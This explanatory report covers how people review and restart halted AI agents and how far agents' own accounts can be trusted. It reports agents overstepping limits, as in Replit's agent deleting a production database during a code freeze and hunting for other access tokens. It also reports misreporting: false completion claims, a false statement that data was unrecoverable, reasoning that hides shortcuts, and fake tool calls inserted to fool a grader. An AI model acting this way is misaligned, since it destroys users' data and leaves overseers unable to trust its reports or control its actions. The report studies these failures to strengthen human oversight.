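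For the database migration, such a recap might read, "Moving customer records to a new table. Next step is to delete the old table." The rejected records appeared only in a tool result, so they would not be in the input to the model writing the recap. The instruction to keep the old table would be in that input only if it was among the last 30 messages and had survived compaction.

The design suits its purpose of reminding users what they were doing. Qwen's designers removed the tool results because they are long and would fill the recap with technical detail. But a colleague who takes over the session needs the facts the recap leaves out.

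*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) tested academic search tools that help people return to their own earlier work. Participants felt better supported in resuming with summaries written by AI than with notes they had written themselves. The researchers suggest that the AI summaries were better structured and took less effort to read. Participants rated how supported they felt, so the result doesn't show that they resumed any better.

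### What a test of resumption would have to add

In most of these experiments, people checked finished work. Hossain and colleagues asked about a pending action, but participants could only approve or deny it, and the experiment did not track what the agent did afterward. A person reviewing a halted agent also decides about actions the agent has not yet proposed, and can narrow its permissions, correct its instructions or have it undo something before it resumes.

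Hapuarachchi and Edwards (2026), in *Omo*, have designed a study that comes closer. Participants will leave several projects and return after a short break and again the next day. By then an agent will have asked a question, left a repair half finished or made a change the person did not expect. To pass, participants must say what the work was meant to achieve, describe what has changed and give the agent a sensible next instruction. The researchers will count unsafe instructions separately, so that a fast but harmful restart does not count as a success. They have not yet reported results.

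A full test of resumption would also let the agent continue in a copy of the real system and record any damage. In some trials, other people would have changed the data during the halt. Each dangerous case would be paired with a harmless one that has an identical prompt, like the version of the migration in which the deletion was safe. A display is useful only if reviewers resume the harmless run and not the dangerous one, because a reviewer who resumes neither is being cautious but has learned nothing from the display.

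An experiment also needs enough trials to detect a difference between displays. If the true rates of unsafe approval for the log and the consequence statement were those Hossain and colleagues measured, an experiment would need about 450 dangerous cases per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They had 120. The number needed would be higher still because decisions by the same reviewer resemble one another. If dangerous halts were as rare in the experiment as they are at work, it would also need many more harmless cases.

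## Whether the account of the agent's actions is true

In their user study, Hossain and colleagues gave people only correct statements about what the agent had done. A reviewer at work may see incorrect ones, so they have to judge how much to believe what the screen shows.

An account of a run can come from four sources. The agent writes a report for the user. Before acting, it also writes out its reasoning, often called its chain of thought. A second model may summarize some of this material. Software that the agent cannot alter, such as a database server, can record events as they happen.

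| Source | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | What the agent presents as done, and any problems it admits | It presents unfinished or unchecked work as done |
| Written reasoning | Assumptions and plans that the agent put into words | It omits something that influenced the action |
| Second model's summary | Where the report and the records disagree, if the model has both | It repeats the agent's claims or misses an error |
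| Recorded events | Which commands ran, with what arguments and results | It has gaps, and it doesn't show what the user wanted |

In the halted database migration, the agent reported that the copy was complete. Its reasoning might have shown that it inferred this from the absence of an error message. A second model given only the report would have repeated the claim. The database's own record would have shown that the new table rejected the data for 1,200 customers.

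### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. It then told Lemkin that the loss was permanent, but rolling the database back to an earlier state worked. In a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

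Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes, which also contradicts the agent.

One condition for restarting is knowing what can be undone, and here the agent made the damage look worse than it was. A user who believed it might have given up on the data, or let the agent build a new database over one they could still restore. Trying the recovery tool on a copy, or reading its documentation, is a better way to find out whether the data can be recovered than asking the agent.

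Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company started automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and began developing a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures make a deletion less likely and easier to reverse, but they don't make the agent's statements about recovery more accurate.

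### How often agents' reports are false

Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

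The researchers also examined 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had then admitted a problem. More than two-thirds of these claims overstated what the work had achieved. Others cited real evidence that was about something else. For example, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". A reviewer who asked for evidence would have received a genuine health check, but the check was of an older version, and the new one had not started.

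Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on one type of claim. They asked agents to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. Each collection was small enough to fit in the model's context window. An agent got credit for a file if it had read even one line found only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in only 20% did it admit the gap. In the rest, it didn't mention the gap.

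Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates would probably be lower on easier work.

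According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in its safety reports, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in coding work in its report on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had reduced false claims in an earlier model by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that work, but they still hid or denied the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

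*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a model that doesn't cheat can still exaggerate how much it has finished.

An agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which programming agents build and improve other agents, found that the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could exceed 10%, and the Replit case shows that an agent's bad news can also be false.

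These studies mostly examined reports on finished work. A halted agent might not claim to have finished the task, but the reviewer still depends on its claims about individual steps, such as "the copy is complete".

### Reading the reasoning to learn why an agent halted

A reviewer can use an agent's written reasoning to find assumptions to check. If the reasoning includes "The copy command ended without an error, so the old table can go", the reviewer knows to count the rows. Written reasoning is less useful for ruling out that a consideration influenced the agent, because a model can act on a consideration without writing it down. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the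 time.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly. Over the run, the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

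Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

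Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning could have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned in its reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out would rise from about 11 to 46.

The finding makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that a halted agent took none. If one run in ten involves a shortcut and the model leaves 11.2% of them unmentioned, a run whose reasoning mentions none has about a 1.2% chance of containing one. If the model leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%. The reviewer cannot tell from the text which kind of model wrote it. When the reasoning does mention a shortcut, that is still a good reason not to resume the agent until someone has checked the result.

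Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Other companies could accidentally create the same pressure if they trained models on reviewers' decisions and the agents that reviewers refused to resume were mainly those that admitted taking shortcuts.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

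However, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports that current models have difficulty controlling what their reasoning contains, which makes deliberate concealment harder. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with more control over its reasoning than any other current model.

Reviewers may not be able to see the agent's reasoning at all. VentureBeat reports that Google hid Gemini's raw reasoning, which developers had used to find where the model went wrong.

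### Having a second model check the report

A second model is most useful when it compares the agent's claims with the records. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that extracts the claims from a report and checks them for the kinds of error found in earlier reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

The researchers then gave the same model the same records and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. In one case, an agent had reported adding "infinite scroll" to a page that had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the model given the simple request did not.

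Even the better checker missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a clean result is not enough to justify an irreversible action. A reviewer also needs to know what the second model had access to. For instance, the model that writes Qwen Code's recaps gets no tool results to compare with the agent's claims.

### Recording events outside the agent's control

A record is independent evidence of what an agent did only if the agent can't write to it. Otherwise, it is no more reliable than the agent's own report. In one incident in 2026, agents that expected an automated grader to inspect their transcripts added fake tool calls to them.

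The record also needs to include the effects of commands. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary build command that, in a project with a malicious component, secretly reads the user's login key and changes a settings file. Neither the prompt nor the agent's output shows this. In one real case, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Many false accounts may come from this lack of information. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of file misuse. Where they could determine how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

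YoloFS, a file system built to supply the missing information, records what each command does to the files. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents with this record noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but YoloFS held them back until the user could review them.

### Approving the action that will run

Even if the record of past events is true, the prompt may still misdescribe the next action. The prompt may show the agent's paraphrase of the action, or the action may change after the reviewer approves it. Hossain and colleagues propose binding each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw, which a harness can do in four steps.

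1. It displays the tool, the target and the other arguments from the pending call itself, instead of the agent's description.
2. When the reviewer approves, it stores those values with the approval.
3. Immediately before execution, it compares the call with the stored values.
4. If anything differs, it cancels the approval and asks again.

The text of a command is often not enough to show what the command will do. Suppose a reviewer reads the script archive.py, which renames the old customer table, and approves the command "python3 archive.py". If the agent then edits the script to delete the table, the command looks the same. The harness therefore has to tie the approval to the script's contents as well, for example by storing a checksum (a short code calculated from the file, which changes if the file is edited). Email attachments need the same protection.

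Binding ensures that the executed action is the approved one, but the situation can still change. Deleting the old table on Monday is the same action as deleting it on Friday, but on Monday it would also destroy the 60 addresses that a colleague corrected on Sunday. Before an irreversible action, the harness should also check whether the target has changed since the reviewer looked at it.

Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that binds approvals in this way and also blocks any action that their monitor classifies as a violation or as unknown. In 120 runs with malicious instructions, the gate reduced those with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The baseline approved every action, so most of the benefit probably came from blocking, and the comparison doesn't show how much binding adds.

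### When the record is too long to read

A complete record of a long run may contain thousands of events, far more than a reviewer can read at each halt. Someone or something has to summarize it, and the reviewer has to trust the summary. On this view, if the agent can't alter the record, the reviewer just relies on the summarizer's accuracy instead of the agent's honesty.

A record alone is not enough, since people with the full log in the consequence-statement study still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. But a reviewer has to take less of a summary on trust if each claim links to the event that supports it and the summary shows where evidence is missing. For example, "All records copied" would link to the row counts of both tables, or be replaced by "unknown" if nobody had counted the rows.

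Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim also name the version it applies to, the conditions of the check and what remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, and reported that it "should start normally". Startup hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have given the result of the limited test and added that "startup in OpenCode remains to be checked".

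Reviewers can then choose what to verify. If three of a summary's 20 claims are false and a reviewer checks five at random, there is a 40% chance of missing all three. It is better to check the evidence on which the next irreversible action depends, even if that is only one entry.

A link can still mislead, as the citations in the Microsoft studies did. The claim "deployed and healthy" could have linked to a real health check of the wrong version. Links also can't show what a summary leaves out. To reduce omissions, software can copy every entry of certain types from the record into the summary, without a model filtering them by importance. These types could include attempted deletions, messages sent outside the company and changes of permissions.

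If the software automatically blocks every case in which evidence is marked unknown, it can block harmless tasks too. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, the share of harmless tasks that an agent completed fell from 83% to 77%. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. They also call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, because nobody knows how often people would use the links to catch the errors.

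## Restart procedures, and when a person should decide

A reviewer with an accurate record on the screen can still press "Resume" without reading it. Engineers in other fields use procedures that make restarting a separate, deliberate act, and designers could adapt several of them for AI agents. Each procedure takes time. For some decisions, a second AI model may do better than a person.

### Separating reset from restart

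Many factory machines have an emergency stop button that stays in once pressed. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, releasing the button must not restart the machine but "only permit restarting". The operator then has to start it with a separate control. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, has the same rule, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. The standard also requires that a person reset the stop intentionally, as quoted by IDEC, which sells such switches.

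Someone who releases the button judges that the emergency is over. To start the machine, a person must also be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, unless the controls prevent a start while anyone is there.

For an agent, a reset would settle the pending action, and a restart would let the agent continue the task. In the database migration, the reviewer could refuse the deletion, and the agent would stay halted until the reviewer had also looked at the next item on its list, the old backups. Claude Code's prompt after repeated blocks combines the two steps, because approving the action also resumes auto mode. When one control performs several actions, the regulation requires the machine to clearly display the action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. The "Resume" button that also turned off prompts for deletions would not meet that requirement.

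The second step adds one click, and people can learn to make two clicks as automatically as one. It is more likely to help if it shows something new, such as the list of queued actions. It also isn't always necessary. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard, and a harness could likewise restart an agent that was only reading files when its connection dropped.

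### Limiting repeated restarts

The Therac-25's limit of five restarts failed because nobody had to find the cause of the halts before reaching it, and reaching it didn't ensure that anyone would. A better limit would count halts with the same cause and require a diagnosis or a different reviewer at the second or third halt.

Some evidence suggests that simply trying again seldom works. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and preventing agents' failures, cites a study by Luan and colleagues in which rerunning failed systems without guidance repaired only 6.90% of the failures. Even if each retry had an independent 6.90% chance of success, five retries would repair only about 30% of failures. Retries are not independent when the cause of the failure persists, so the real figure is probably lower. Each retry may also send another email or issue another refund.

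A strict limit would also block sensible retries, such as repeating a read after a server was briefly unavailable. The harness can exempt temporary faults it recognizes if repeating the action does no harm.

### Asking for a cause or a prediction

A harness could require reviewers to write down why the agent halted, or what they expect it to do next, before the resume button works. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt a quick judgment to make the person think, as a checklist does in aviation or a "time-out" does before a medical diagnosis.

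*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognize the right ingredient. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

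When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately chose the AI's ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. The forcing functions raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people without AI advice chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions. The forcing functions therefore reversed a little less than half of the drop in correct choices caused by the bad advice. When the researchers counted the ingredient and its replacement together, the difference in following wrong advice was no longer significant (30% versus 26%). Participants also found the system more complex with a forcing function.

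Later studies give mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people from Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that made mistakes. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgment. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues gave people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. People relied on wrong suggestions less with a partial explanation than with none, but least with a full one. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

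Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an agent's work, described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people an AI system's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

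The group that looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately, but its advantage was significant only over the "what if" group, not over the group without questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group did significantly worse than the group without questions.

The second analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups, and also reverses whether tasks with a planted error were easier than those without. Both reversals would occur if the statistical model had accidentally been set up to predict wrong answers instead of right ones. In that case, the adjusted result would be good evidence for asking about assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and until someone checks the data, we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions help.

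None of these experiments involved a halted agent, and none asked people to predict its next action. Asking the reviewer for a prediction has an advantage over asking for a written cause, because the harness can check the prediction. If the reviewer of the migration expects the agent to copy the missing records next, but it asks to delete a backup, the harness can halt it again because the reviewer has evidently misunderstood the run. A reviewer can also more easily write "looks fine" when asked for the cause than when asked for a prediction.

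### A second reviewer

The rule that two people must agree before a reactor restarts could also apply to agents. This would require more than a backup reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's advice to companies that build agents, recommends passing a request to a second reviewer if the first doesn't respond in time. That keeps the agent from waiting forever, but only one person checks the request.

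The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such reviewers would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent, but probably fewer in practice, because both would be reading the same uninformative prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A colleague's approval could have the same effect, so the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

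Having two people approve a restart helps more if they look at different evidence. In the migration, one could read the user's messages while the other counted the rows. This takes roughly twice the working time and leads to more needless refusals, since either person can block a harmless restart. If each wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, the pair could refuse almost 6%. The procedure therefore suits decisions such as deleting a customer database, but not every halt.

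### Rolling back and correcting the mistake

The reviewer can also return the agent to a point before its mistake and let it continue from there, but this does little good if nobody corrects what went wrong. Canale and Soulis tested this in a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, keeping only failures that recurred reliably. When they restored one of these runs and repeated the agent's own action, the agent completed the task 3.5% of the time on average. When a model instead chose one step and replaced the agent's action there, the success rate was up to 51 percentage points higher.

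A bad correction can be worse than none. In one run, the agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries, issued the refunds and sent an email that lacked required content. Thirteen models diagnosed the run. Nine corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five when it sent the original email. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund.

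A real company can't restore everything the way a simulator can, because it can't take back a refund or an email. Rolling back can also erase changes other people made, such as the weekend's customer sign-ups in the migration example. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, include safe rollback among the design problems that determine whether people can usefully interrupt an agent. Much of what can be restored depends on choices made before the halt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin, which leave the reviewer something to restore.

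### Resuming with fewer permissions

Programmers use a "circuit breaker" to stop one program from repeatedly calling another that is failing. After several failures the breaker opens and blocks all calls. After a waiting period it becomes "half-open" and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If they fail, it opens again.

A halted agent could resume in a similar half-open state. In the migration, it might read both tables and copy the missing records but not delete anything. Under a comparable rule in the Machinery Regulation, a machine that must run with a guard removed may operate its dangerous functions only at reduced risk and only while someone holds the control.

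A circuit breaker's trial calls are useful evidence because the calls that follow are much like them, but ten harmless reads by an agent are little evidence that its first deletion will be safe. The harness should therefore restore one type of permission at a time, and halt the agent again when it first uses a dangerous one. The extra halts can get people into the habit of approving them. The agent may also look for a way around the missing permission, as one agent did when it searched configuration files for other access tokens, so the limit has to be set in the account's rights, where the agent can't change it.

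### People or software

Anthropic argues for letting software decide. Its automatic check far outperformed the paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the check by inserting synthetic dangerous actions into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

Another test that Anthropic cites is weaker evidence that the check works. The company Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to take over agents with hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without the check, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

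Those who want people to decide argue that some decisions need things software lacks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists human authority, judgment about context and clarification of the user's intent.

The argument about intent is strong when the relevant fact isn't written down. For example, a model can find the user's instruction to keep the old table until the accounts department has closed the month, but if nobody has recorded whether the month is closed, someone has to ask. A reviewer from another team may not know either, so this is a reason to involve someone who would know, which a generic approval prompt doesn't do.

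The argument from responsibility combines two claims. The first is that only the owner of some data can permit an agent to send it outside the company, so a model can't give that permission, however accurately it recognizes danger. The second is that a person should be accountable for the outcome. Accountability gives anyone harmed someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't improve the decision, and a reviewer who faces hundreds of prompts a day may take the blame for decisions they had no time to make.

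People may also cope better with situations that the designers of a check did not foresee, but the evidence is thin. In the first 94 participants of Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about six percentage points more of the agent's overreach than an automatic condition did, a difference that may be due to chance. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 points less than approving each action did. This suggests that people judge a specific action better than they predict which actions they will want to forbid. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the actions that went too far, which shows that reviewers can do much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

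Attacks can also target reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. These users may contribute more by watching for trouble than by answering approval prompts.

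The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It makes sense for software to screen every action and for people to decide questions of purpose, ownership and irreversible damage.

### AI supervisors that must choose to proceed or intervene

Software can also make the reviewer's decision about a whole run. Canale and Soulis tested five AI models as supervisors of other agents. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor read the run so far and answered "proceed" or "intervene". It could intervene once per run, by replacing the pending action. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisor was not told which.

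To measure the effect, the researchers let the agent continue five times after the intervention and five times after its own original action, then compared the success rates.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Gain in success on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
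| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them. GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions show why. They often came early and made the agent look up another document or order, but the agent then carried on alone and could still make its original mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol instead saw a complete run and knew that it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference between them.

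A company that chose a supervisor because it explained past failures well could therefore end up with a poor one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best supervisor.

False alarms did little harm in this test because the agents usually completed the task anyway. They would matter more if a person had to respond to each one, especially since failures are rarer in real work than in the benchmark. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs would fail. At the rates in the table, Claude Haiku 5.5 would interrupt about 40 of the other 990, and GPT-6 Luna would interrupt more than 300. These rates are very uncertain because the test included only 25 successful runs.

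The benchmark doesn't show whether people or software should decide, because no people took part. It used one simulated business and relatively small models as agents. The supervisors watched each run from the start and could correct it only once, whereas a reviewer who arrives after a halt can also change the instructions and permissions.

### When review pays for itself

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents and what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that resuming the agent does harm, and *L* the loss if it does. The reviewer catches a share *h* of harmful resumptions but also refuses a share *f* of harmless ones. Each review costs *c*, and each refusal of a harmless resumption costs *D*.

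Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, it is *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*, plus the cost of the review and of needless refusals. Review therefore pays when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose one resumption in 100 does harm, and each harmful resumption costs $10,000. A reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would save an average of $13.60 per review, and a check with the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's automatic check would save $89.

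To estimate the net value, suppose that a person paid $60 an hour takes three minutes per request and wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, and that each needless refusal costs the company $50. Suppose also that the automatic check costs one cent and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate in Anthropic's early test.

| Who reviews | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
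| Person alone | $13.60 | $4.50 | $9.10 |
| Automatic check alone | $89.00 | $0.20 | $88.80 |
| Person, after the automatic check has allowed the action | $0.60 | $4.50 | −$3.90 |

The last row is low because the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check had let through. Adding a reviewer who performed as they did would pay only if the loss exceeded about $80,000. This supports reserving human review for high-stakes cases, or giving reviewers enough information to catch what the software misses.

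A longer review costs more but may also catch more. At $60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $15. With the same refusals, the reviewer would have to catch about 16.5% of harmful resumptions to break even, which is only slightly more than the testers caught by answering prompts in the middle of their work.

Both catch rates come from tests of single, clearly dangerous commands. Resuming a run allows many later actions, and nobody has measured how often people or software catch a harmful resumption. The value of *h* must also be based on harm prevented, not alarms raised. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run, but most of those runs would still have failed if it had let the agents continue afterward.

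If a service is down while the agent waits, the cost of review includes that downtime, which is easy to overlook. An average loss is also a poor measure of a rare disaster that would bankrupt the company, so a cautious owner would pay more to prevent one than the formula gives.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice unexpected behavior, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and bring it to a safe halt with a button or similar procedure. The article has no rule about restarting. The duty to watch for unexpected behavior arguably applies to a restart too, but the article doesn't require anyone to find out why the system stopped before restarting it.

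Article 14 has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An agent that moves customer records for a retailer would normally not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover it even then.

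The Machinery Regulation is much more specific about restarts. After any stoppage, a person must deliberately operate a control to restart the machine, except where restarting creates no hazard. The system may let a remote supervisor start a self-driving machine only if they can see its movements and working area, directly or through a device, and its protective devices are working. The information they receive must give a "complete and accurate view" of what the machine is doing. A comparable rule for software agents would require the "Resume" button to stay disabled until the reviewer could see the state of the files and databases the agent was changing, and the software had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

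Recent guidance on agents comes closer to such a rule, but it isn't binding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a principle found on major agent platforms that an agent should pause before consequential actions and resume only after an "explicit, recorded decision". AWS recommends that a request for review include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run, and that the company log who decided, when and why. Its list doesn't mention what has changed since the halt or what the user has forbidden, the two facts that mattered most in the database migration.

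Feng and colleagues argue that governments could regulate agents through their user interfaces, just as they already require unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails. They would start with features that developers have little commercial reason to add. A check that slows people down before they restart an agent is one such feature.
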